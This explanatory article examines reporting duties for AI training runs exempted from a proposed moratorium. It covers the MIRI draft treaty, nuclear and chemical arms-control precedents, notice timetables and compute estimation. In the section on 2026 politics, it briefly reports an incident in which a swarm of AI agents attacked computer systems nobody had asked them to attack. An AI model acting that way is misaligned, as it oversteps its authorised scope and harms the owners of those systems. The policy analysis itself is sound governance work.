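# Declaration and reporting duties for AI training runs exempted from a moratorium

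## Exempted training runs and why they would be declared

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would impose a moratorium, an agreed ban on AI training runs above a stated size. Some would also let an international authority exempt particular runs, which could then go ahead under certain conditions. The other conditions depend on a declaration, a formal statement of facts about the run that the developer or its state is responsible for getting right. The declaration would cover how much computing the run uses, on which chips and in which building, its data and methods, what the resulting model can do, and where the model is afterwards. No such moratorium is in force as of December 2026. The duties exist only in draft treaties, though existing AI law and older arms control agreements contain duties similar to most of them.

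### How training works

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The developer splits a huge body of text and other data into small pieces called tokens. Specialised chips run a batch of tokens through the function, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, calculate how a slight change to each weight would have reduced the error, and make that change. A large run repeats this cycle with new batches hundreds of thousands of times or more. All the chips work on one shared set of weights and must keep exchanging results, so big runs usually happen in data centres where fast cables link thousands of chips.

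This first, large stage is pre-training. Post-training covers everything later, including practice on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted towards whatever scored well. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, mostly so as not to lose weeks of work if hardware fails. A checkpoint is also a working model, and anyone with access can copy it like any other file.

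The usual measure of a run's size is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. In a hypothetical run, 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, running for 45 days at 40% of their peak speed. That takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At two bytes per weight, the finished model would take up about 140 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H100s could run it.

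That last contrast is why the proposals target training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training on that scale is hard to hide, while a finished model is easy to hide, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

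### The MIRI draft and its carve-outs

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Other runs above 10^22 FLOP would have to be reported in advance, approved and monitored. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

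Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used training compute as a proxy. The 10^24 FLOP threshold is slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already crossed the threshold, and the post-training limit is meant for them. Many of their weights are free to download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. For the same reason, the draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. The wording also covers post-training of new models, although the commentary explains the limit only by reference to old ones. The reporting threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is about a week's work for 16 H100s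 at close to peak speed, which is more than a hobbyist would use by accident.

The example run exceeds the ban's limit sixfold. It could go ahead only under a clause in Article IV that lets the authority, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body, authorise "specific carveouts". These cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can either permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the authority's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto a carve-out. The version of *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires a two-thirds vote of the council. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the clause as covering specialised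 runs for purposes such as narrow safety or medical work. The clause is looser than that, since "other activities" could be almost anything that the Director-General and the council accept.

Under the draft's definitions, a run that breaks the limits without explicit authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Credible evidence of such an attempt can lead to sanctions and, in the extreme case, to cyber or military action. A 45-day run for a medical project could therefore be grounds for an attack if the authority had not approved it, or if the run did not match what the authority approved.

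The text gives little detail on how anyone would establish that match. The developer's state would report the run before it starts, with code, data and a FLOP estimate, and the run would use techniques from an approved list on chips that the state had already registered. The authority could then monitor the run, ask for checkpoints and order a pause. The only text on how the monitoring would work is a bracketed note that "initial details for such monitoring would need to be described in an Annex", and nobody has written the annex. Scher and colleagues can fairly reply that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But for an exempted run those details are most of what matters, because the run is restricted only by the conditions of its exemption.

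The two versions of the draft also differ, apparently by mistake, in which runs developers must report. The 2025 report requires reporting for any run above 10^22 FLOP, including exempted runs. The website version requires it only for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, the website version would not require developers to report the largest and riskiest permitted runs, which would be subject only to "oversight", a term whose meaning is unclear.

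### Exemptions in other drafts

MIRI's exemptions depend on a training run's purpose, whereas earlier proposals mostly exempted a particular institution. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a global moratorium on advanced AI development outside a single body owned by the member states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed this and similar plans. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulation at 10^21 FLOP and reserve runs above 10^24 FLOP for the consortium. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and cap the laboratory's own runs at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

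The compute-cap treaty that Wasil wrote with Miotti and published contained no such consortium, and a reader who commented on *international treaty for global compute caps* welcomed the omission. The reader argued that a cap makes sense because nobody knows how to build general AI safely, whether they are a company, an army or an international organisation. This is a strong objection to exempting an institution so that it can build what the treaty forbids everyone else to build. It is a weaker objection to exempting a medical or driving model, which is supposed to be a different and safer kind of system. But the authority would have to know that the model is of that kind, and it could not tell from the chip count or the FLOP total. A 70-billion-weight model for medical research and a general assistant of the same size can look identical from outside the building. An exemption by purpose therefore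 depends much more on what the developer declares about data, methods and test results.

Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a treaty without a flat ban. National AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, above which every developer would have to pass audits of its models, security and governance. Evaluations would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory. In effect, it would permit every large run subject to conditions, and the developer would owe much the same information as the holder of a MIRI carve-out. The main difference is that a developer that fails to persuade the authority under MIRI's draft never starts, whereas under the conditional treaty a run can be well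 under way when the institutes find the risk unacceptable.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to declare. Suppose that the developer of the example run truthfully reports 4,096 chips, 45 days, 15 trillion tokens and the final weights, but does not mention that a team in another city took a checkpoint from day 40 and trained it for a month with reinforcement learning. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it omits the most capable model the project produced.

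*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides verification in nearly the same way. To check correctness, inspectors would have to confirm that the developer produced its models as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To check completeness, they would have to account for all the computing in known data centres and check that nobody has hidden others. A developer can help with most of this by giving inspectors access to its records and premises, but it cannot prove that there is no secret data centre elsewhere, so that task falls to chip tracking and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually cover all four tasks with six largely independent methods, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, though engineers have yet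 to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

Most work on verification has addressed a simpler case than an exempted run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, first sets aside hardware too weak for a large training run and then looks for ways to show that the remaining chips are not doing one. That is enough under a plain ban, where any sign of large-scale training is a sign of a violation. At an exempted site, large-scale training is expected, so detecting it does not show whether the rules have been broken. Inspectors have to show that the chips are doing the approved run and nothing more. As Barnett writes, monitoring "must be able to verify that only approved workloads are running". Barnett's last resort for a low-trust situation is to switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they have no power, but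 that would end the run that the authority had approved.

If the developer of the example run diverted a tenth of its computing to a second, secret model, that model would receive 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about sixty times the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report. Even one percent would be about six times that level. An inspector who could measure total computing to within ten percent could therefore miss a run that the treaty treats as a serious matter. An exemption also gives a developer much of what it would otherwise have to assemble in secret to cheat: the cluster, the staff, the data and an innocent explanation for the electricity use.

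Declarations are most useful when the developer commits to the details of a run before it starts and inspectors can compare the run with those commitments while it is under way. A single report at the end would be of limited use. If the run produced a dangerous model, finding a false statement a month later would not let the authority reverse this, because by then copies may exist that nobody can trace.

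Honest developers would also have reason to withhold information, because training code and data are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Under the 2025 text of the MIRI draft, the authority would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China. Under the website version, it would keep that information private unless it found a violation. Sharing the information would give the two rival powers more reason to trust the result, but it would also give companies more reason to declare as little as they can.

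Even a correct and complete declaration would not make a run safe. Baker and colleagues stress that proving compliance with a technical rule, such as a FLOP limit or a score below some level on a test, does not show that the rule prevents the harm people were worried about.

### The politics in late 2026

Calls to restrain AI development grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to increase model capabilities more slowly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly backed the call, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein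 In AI* (2026). Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

An outright ban has different supporters. On September 29, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts issued a joint statement demanding an immediate global moratorium on the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The full text, in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), lists five conditions for lifting the ban, including independent certification of models before release, access for regulators to the systems and information they need, and disclosure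 by companies of serious incidents and failed tests. A declaration would contain much of this, although the signatories ask for it as a condition for ending a moratorium, not for granting an exception to one.

Amodei does not want a moratorium. The September essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Amodei instead proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without restraint), and a paced frontier. Anthropic has begun working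 with embedded evaluators voluntarily. Such evaluators could check many of the statements in a declaration, whether or not a treaty requires one.

No binding ban on large training runs exists, and governments have not gone beyond calls and plans. In late November the UN Secretary-General urged countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement was missing. MIRI does not expect states to adopt the draft all at once. It outlines a path on which the United States and China would first track their own chips and share some information, then notify each other of major training runs in advance, before either had agreed to limit them.

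## The timetable of notices before, during and after a run

Article IV of the MIRI draft contains part of a timetable. Both versions of the article require a report before training begins, but neither specifies how long before, and they differ on who has to approve the run.

In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the authority has 30 days to respond, and no response within that time counts as approval. The authority can extend this deadline any number of times by sending a notice, though a state can appeal against excessive delay. The 2025 text by Scher and colleagues instead requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the facility. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse approval or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for their decision.

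The authority can extend the 30 days with a short notice, so a run would gain approval by silence mainly when the authority was too overworked or careless to send one. In that case, probably nobody would have read the code either. Under the two-signature rule, a Chinese medical model could wait indefinitely for an American signature, and Article IV does not require the Americans to give reasons. For a run above the ban's limit, it seems better for silence to mean refusal, but with a fixed date for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. The website version's reporting rules leave out the largest runs, so a carve-out for the example run would have to adopt the procedure expressly.

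Both versions have the same rules for the period after training starts. The authority approves a list of small modifications in advance, and the state reports each one when the developer makes it. The state also hands over checkpoints on request, including the final model. But Article IV does not define a small modification, set a deadline for handing over checkpoints or provide for changes that are not on the list. It also requires no closing report, so nobody has to state how much computing the run used or explain any difference from the estimate. Elsewhere, the 2025 text requires states to update their register of chips at least every 90 days, but the example run could begin and end between two updates.

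### Notices for peaceful nuclear explosions

The closest precedent is a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1976. Two years earlier they had agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. The Soviet Union also wanted to continue its large programme of nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as making underground gas stores. Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet side, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that it was practically impossible to distinguish weapons tests from peaceful explosions. The negotiators settled for a formal rule that any explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere had to be peaceful. Timerbaev concedes that a state could still have hidden a weapons test in a peaceful project.

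For this reason, peaceful explosions did not get a higher limit. According to a briefing paper in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1976), the two sides tried hard to find a way to permit single peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons without any benefit to weapons programmes, and found none. MIRI's carve-outs would permit training runs of an otherwise forbidden size because of their stated purpose, an approach these negotiators gave up on for explosions.

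The *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* set most deadlines for notices before an explosion by counting back from the day when crews would begin placing the explosives in the ground. The first notice was due 90 days before that day, or 180 days if the planned yield exceeded 100 kilotons. It gave the explosion's purpose, date, yield, rough location and type of rock, as well as any features of the project that could affect how the yield was measured or the purpose confirmed. These details only had to be as precise as the state's plans allowed at the time, but the state had to provide them with full precision 60 days before placement began.

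Bigger explosions required more detail at the 60-day mark. Above 50 kilotons, the state had to give the number of explosives and the yield, depth and relative position of each. Above 75 kilotons, it also had to give a full geological description of the site, including the density and porosity of the rock. Above 100 kilotons, it also had to give a detailed map and a list of the installations connected with the explosion. Two days before an explosion of any size, the state had to give the planned time of detonation to the second.

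The state had to give timely notice of any change to this information. If a change required more extensive verification than the original plan, the state had to wait at least 90 days after the notice before carrying out the explosion, unless both sides agreed on an earlier date. For emergencies, the protocol shortened the notice to 30 days and capped the yield at 100 kilotons. Within 90 days after any explosion, the state had to report the actual time and yield, confirm its earlier information and explain any differences. For a year, the other side could ask for clarification, and the state had to answer within 30 days.

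Observers had a right to attend only when the planned combined yield of a group of explosions exceeded 150 kilotons. Between 100 and 150 kilotons they could attend if both sides thought it useful, and below 100 the protocol made no provision for them. According to the State Department's paper, the checks grew with the opportunity to cheat. Above 500 kilotons, for example, observers could set up their own seismometers around the site, because a large group of explosions might conceal an undeclared one. Similarly, a bigger approved training run can hide a bigger secret one. That is a good reason to require more from larger runs, but the tiers should also account for cluster size, because a developer could declare a small run on a very large cluster and use the remaining chips for something else.

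### The 1990 protocol and the unused observer rules

The 1976 protocol never took effect. Timerbaev writes that even its intrusive monitoring was not enough for the US Senate. In June 1990 the two governments signed a stricter protocol to replace it, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet programme had already ended by then, with its last explosion in 1988. According to NTI's *PNE Treaty*, neither country has carried out a peaceful explosion since the treaty entered into force, so no observer attended one under either protocol.

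The 1976 observer rules would rarely have applied even if they had been in force. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1997) counts 122 Soviet explosions between 1965 and 1988, and the great majority of the devices had yields of 2 to 20 kilotons. The protocol is therefore good evidence of what two hostile governments were prepared to sign, but not of how well its timetable would have worked.

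There is some evidence that asking questions helps. While the treaties awaited ratification, both sides observed the 150-kiloton limit and quietly inquired when an explosion seemed to exceed it. A Soviet document of 1985 that Timerbaev kept lists 13 American inquiries since 1976 and eight Soviet ones since 1978. Many of the suspicious signals had a geological explanation. An explosion in the hard rock of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, for instance, produced a stronger seismic signal than an equal one in Nevada. Inspectors who measure a training run from outside should expect similar false alarms, and they will need a way to ask about suspicious readings without accusing anyone of a violation.

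An activity can also exceed its agreed limit while others are observing it. In 1988 the two countries held a joint experiment in Nevada to test their methods of measuring yield, with an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Timerbaev, citing an interview with the Russian official Viktor Mikhailov, gives the actual yield as 180 kilotons. A developer has less excuse for exceeding its FLOP estimate, because it can count operations during the run and stop before it goes over.

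The 1990 protocol, which accompanies the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), changed the timetable in several ways that matter for training runs:

- By 1 July each year, each side had to say how many explosions above 35 kilotons it planned for the following calendar year.
- Every explosion above 35 kilotons required 180 days' notice. The other side had to reply at least 150 days ahead, stating whether it would inspect the site or, above 50 kilotons, measure the yield. If it declined, it lost the right to do either, unless the location or date later changed substantially.
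- The protocol listed changes that could trigger the 90-day wait: a new location, a different number of explosives, a different yield, a different purpose, or a delay of more than 90 days.
- The rules on notices no longer included a report of the yield within 90 days. The state had only to confirm the detonation time within ten days, and the other side could measure any explosion above 50 kilotons for itself.

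This last change suggests that the two governments trusted measurements more than reports. The list of changes also improves on the 1976 wording, which left the two sides to argue over whether a change called for more verification.

### Chemicals and ozone-depleting substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers exceptions that continue for years, whereas the exception in both nuclear protocols is a single event. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and VX, which a state may make or keep only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars a state from ever holding more than one tonne of these agents in total, or acquiring more than one tonne in a year. The state makes them mainly at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. It can approve other facilities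 to make up to 10 kilograms a year each, but only one of these may work on protection against chemical weapons. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything.

The state must declare a new facility 180 days before it begins to operate and give the same notice of planned changes to it. It must also agree detailed inspection procedures with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) before the facility opens. After that, two declarations are due each year: a forecast of the coming year's production, 90 days before the year begins, and an account of what the facility made, used and stored, within 90 days after the year ends. Before a Schedule 1 chemical goes to another country, both states must give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country. An exception added later to the annex allows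 notice at the time of transfer for tiny medical quantities of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

This system is in regular use, unlike the observer rules for nuclear explosions. According to OPCW (2025), 24 states had declared Schedule 1 facilities, and their forecasts for 2026 were due on 2 October 2025. Britain sent its forecast six weeks early, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. By the end of May 2025, 83 states had filed accounts of all their declarable chemical activities in 2024. The OPCW found that 69 of them had sent at least part on time and 14 had sent everything late. A higher share met the OPCW's deadline for forecasts, with 39 of the 41 states that had activities to declare for 2025 doing so at least in part. The two groups differ, so this may not mean that states take forecasts more seriously. Missed deadlines are common enough that the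 authority could not treat every late notice as a sign of cheating.

Article IV has no equivalent of the one-tonne total limit per state. Neither version of the MIRI draft limits how many exempted runs a country may have or how much computing they may use in total. A state could therefore obtain a dozen exemptions, each reasonable on its own, and keep a large part of its AI industry training models.

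The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, grants exceptions for limited periods. A country that still needs a banned substance nominates the use and the quantity, a panel of experts reviews the request, and the parties decide at their annual meeting. Under decision IV/25 of 1992, an "essential use" must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and must have no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the best-known example. Decision IX/6 of 1997 created a similar "critical use" exemption for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil. Countries with exemptions report each year how much they have used and how much remains in stock, and all parties report their production and trade within nine months of the end of the year.

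For 2005, the first year of the methyl bromide ban in developed countries, the United States obtained an exemption for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, although the amount shrank in later years. Because the parties had to renew the exemption, they could ask each time whether an alternative had become available. A carve-out under the MIRI draft has no expiry date, and a similar renewal rule would help. If a run of 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a medical model to do its job, the developer should not be able to rely on an old permission for six times as much.

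### A timetable for the example run

The table combines these rules into a timetable for the 45-day run. Training begins on day 0 and ends on day 45.

| Day | What is due | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| −180, once per facility | Description of the site and agreed inspection procedures | Schedule 1 |
| −90 | Purpose, place, chips, dates and planned FLOP, as far as known | 1976 protocol |
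| −60 | The complete declaration, with a list of changes that may be needed | Both nuclear protocols and Article IV |
| −30 | The authority's decision, with reasons; silence means refusal | Article IV, with the website's default reversed |
| −2 | Exact starting time | Both nuclear protocols |
| 0 to 45 | Daily FLOP totals; listed changes as they happen; checkpoints within a day of a request | Article IV, with time limits added |
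| 46 | Actual end, total FLOP and whereabouts of the weights | No close precedent |
| 135 | Full account, with differences from the plan explained | 1976 protocol |
| Until 410 | Answers to questions within 30 days | Both nuclear protocols |

The long deadlines work best before the run. For a run six times over the ban's limit, 90 days' notice should be enough if inspectors have already had 180 days to examine the data centre, as they do for a Schedule 1 facility. By analogy with the nuclear protocols, such a run might belong in the 180-day tier, but those protocols required so much notice partly because each explosion took place somewhere new, and observers had to ship in equipment and study the local rock. A data centre stays in the same place, so inspectors can do the 180-day examination once instead of repeating it for each run.

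Ninety days is still twice the length of the run. The chips can do other permitted work in the meantime, so the main burden is that the developer has to settle its methods 60 days before the run starts. That would be a serious handicap in a commercial race, but it is a modest requirement for an exception to a moratorium that has largely stopped the race. It also gives the authority 30 days to examine a declaration that is no longer changing.

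A yearly forecast of exempted runs would help the authority hire and assign inspectors, but it could not replace notice of each run. Under the Schedule 1 deadline, a developer would have to announce a run planned for December about 14 months ahead. Few developers know their plans that early, so states would guess or list every run they might want.

### Changes during the run

Neither nuclear protocol requires notices during an explosion, and Schedule 1 relies on inspections and on-site instruments during the year. Training runs need much more frequent reports. The example run performs about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes the MIRI draft's reporting threshold in less than two hours and the ban's limit in about a week. If totals were reported weekly, the cluster could do enough computing for a forbidden run between reports. Daily totals are a more reasonable minimum, and software can produce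 them automatically.

Training plans also change during a run. If the model's prediction error suddenly jumps, engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data, or make smaller adjustments to the weights. Technicians replace chips that fail. A 90-day wait after such a change would be unworkable, and even a 30-day review would be too slow to be useful for most of the run, since a developer who asked on day 20 might not get an answer until day 50.

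MIRI's list of pre-approved modifications is better for routine changes. The developer would submit the list with its declaration, and each item would have a limit. For example, the developer could return only to checkpoints from the previous five days. The list would also need a limit on the combined effect of the changes, because ten extensions of five percent each would raise the example run from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 10^25 FLOP.

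The 1990 protocol is a useful guide for changes that are not on the list. A new location in the protocol corresponds to moving to another building or adding chips, and a different number of explosives corresponds to training a second model from the same checkpoint. A higher FLOP total and a different purpose have direct equivalents in the protocol. The developer should have to stop before making any of these changes and wait a few days, rather than 90, for a decision. Stopping is much easier for a training run than for an explosion, because the developer can save a checkpoint, use the chips for something else and resume from the same point. If the authority missed its deadline, the developer could continue with the original plan but could not make the change.

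An engineer might find on day 12 of a run that the cluster has been training on documents that the declaration left out. The developer should have to report such an error within a day. The authority should treat a prompt correction more leniently than an error that its own inspectors find, because otherwise the engineer has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Article IV has no emergency procedure for training runs. The 1976 protocol's 30 days would be too long to wait for a medical model that doctors needed during an epidemic. Under decision IX/7 of the Montreal Protocol, a country can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after simply notifying the secretariat, and experts review the case later. That is fast enough, but a review after a training run could not prevent the creation of a dangerous model. A safer version would limit emergency runs to a size well below that allowed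 for ordinary exemptions, as both precedents do for their own quantities, and still require inspectors on site from the first day.

### After the run

Yearly accounts fail most clearly at the end of a run. If a run ended in mid-February, an account on the Schedule 1 timetable would not be due until the end of March the following year, more than 13 months later. The 1976 protocol's 90-day deadline is better, but still too long for the most important facts. A nuclear device is destroyed when it explodes, whereas a training run leaves a 140-gigabyte file that can be copied in minutes over a fast connection. If the same cluster moved straight to undeclared post-training, it would pass the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 17 hours. The developer should therefore report the end of the run, the FLOP total and the location of the weights within a day. The Schedule 1 rule on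 transfers could also apply to the weights, so that both sender and recipient would have to give notice before any copy left the declared site.

The developer need not submit the full account until day 135. By then it will have had time to reconcile its logs, and the authority can compare them with its own measurements. The year for questions also suits a training run, perhaps better than it suited an explosion, because new tests may reveal abilities that nobody looked for at first. But the year is useful only if the evidence still exists. Developers routinely delete old checkpoints because they take up a lot of storage, so the exemption would have to specify which checkpoints and logs the developer must keep until day 410, and for longer if a question is still open.

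## Declaring the compute budget

The developer would declare the planned FLOP before the run and the actual total after it. Developers usually estimate the total from either the model or the hardware rather than counting the operations. The European Commission allows either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to their models.

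### Two ways to estimate a run

For most language models, the total is roughly six operations for every weight and every training token. When the model predicts the next token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations. For the example run:

6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

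The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they run and their utilization, which is the share of the peak speed that the run actually uses. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Forty-five days are 3,888,000 seconds, so:

4,096 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 3,888,000 seconds × 40% = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

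The authority should ask for both estimates and all their inputs, but agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are correct. A developer that knows the first result can choose a utilization figure that makes the second match, and an inspector cannot verify that figure by counting chips or checking the run's dates.

Developers could also cheat by understating utilization. Even well-run clusters stay far below their peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At full speed, the example cluster could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 45 days, 2.5 times the declared amount. Much of the waiting is unavoidable, so no developer could use all of that difference, but one could run the chips at 50% and report 40%. That would hide 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft allows for an entire run without an exemption. Even one percentage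 point is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the draft's post-training limit. Measurements of power and chip activity can narrow the range of plausible utilization, but the developer should also have to report utilization for each day and keep the records behind it.

When a developer does not publish its utilization, outsiders have to guess it. In one worked example, the European Commission took a figure of 370,000 H100 hours from a developer's description of its model and assumed 50% utilization, which gave 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 40% would have given 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

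The MIRI draft makes a similar assumption when it estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold. This is correct if each chip averages its full FP16 speed. Scher and colleagues get that average by assuming 50% utilization in FP8, an 8-bit format in which an H100's peak speed is twice as high. In FP16 at 40% utilization, the same chips would need about 18 days. The faster figure is right for their purpose of deciding how many chips people may own without monitoring. In a declaration, however, a utilization figure means little without the number format. If the example run used FP8 at 40% of the higher peak, it would finish in 22.5 days, leaving the cluster free for the rest of the declared time.

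The estimate from the model needs fewer assumptions, but the developer still has to count the weights and tokens correctly. The estimate applies to "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time. If a model has 700 billion weights but uses 70 billion of them per token, the developer should multiply by 70 billion, because using 700 billion would make the total ten times too high. The token count must also include repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

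The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. To estimate how much this work matters, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compares the passage length with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. The Commission cites that paper in a footnote but says the work is negligible if the model has far more weights than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. This looks like a slip, because practically every language model passes that test. A model with 70 billion weights might be about 8,000 values wide. The omitted work would then add roughly 8% to the total for passages of 8,000 tokens and would double it for passages of 100,000. A declaration therefore has to include the passage length.

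*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and why the field needs standard methods. A treaty would need standard methods even more, because without them two honest developers could declare quite different totals for the same run.

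### What to count

Under the MIRI draft, a developer counts the total number of operations in the format it uses or the equivalent number of FP16 operations, whichever is higher. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It has the same rule. Neither text defines "equivalent", but the natural reading is to convert by number of bits, as the draft does when it measures chip speed. A 32-bit operation would then count as two, while an 8-bit operation would still count as one instead of a half. Without this rule, the developer of the example run could switch to FP8 and declare half as much.

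The Commission has a simpler rule, which counts every operation once in any format. The two rules differ only for formats above 16 bits and for runs that mix formats, where the MIRI wording is ambiguous. For a run with half its operations in 8-bit formats and half in 32-bit, the MIRI total would exceed the Commission's by 25% if the developer compared MIRI's two methods once for the whole run, and by 50% if it compared them for each operation. Since most of the arithmetic in large runs now uses 16 bits or fewer, the Commission's rule would give similar totals and be easier to check.

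Repeated work is a bigger practical problem. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This adds at most about a third to the arithmetic, so the example cluster might perform 8.4 × 10^24 operations in a 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeats, but the MIRI definition refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include them. Leaving them out makes sense for a limit on the model, because the repeats do not improve it. But a counter on the chips would include them and show 53% utilization instead of 40%. An honest developer could then appear to be hiding a second run, unless it had declared the totals with and without repeats.

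The total also depends on which kinds of work it counts, such as distillation and work on reward models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, parent model. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

| Does it add to the run's total? | European Commission | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
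| Generating private training text, including rejected text | Yes | Unclear |
| Generating training text that is public | No | Unclear |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No | No, but may be runs in their own right |
| Training a reward model | No | No, but a run in its own right |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No, but a run in its own right |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses or merges | Yes | No rule for adding it |
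| Testing the model | No | No |

The Commission's column applies to models that may pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most advanced models. Its general rule is to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's weights, including reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, but the draft does not specify which of these activities' computing should be added together into a single total.

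In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer may train it on only the best ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, each token it keeps takes about 20 operations per weight to generate and six to train on. A developer who counted only the training step would report less than a quarter of the compute used. For a model with 70 billion weights, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow training on about 240 billion tokens if only that step counted, but about 55 billion if generation counted too. The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but it covers a similar case. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The moratorium's annex should include the same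 rule for reinforcement learning.

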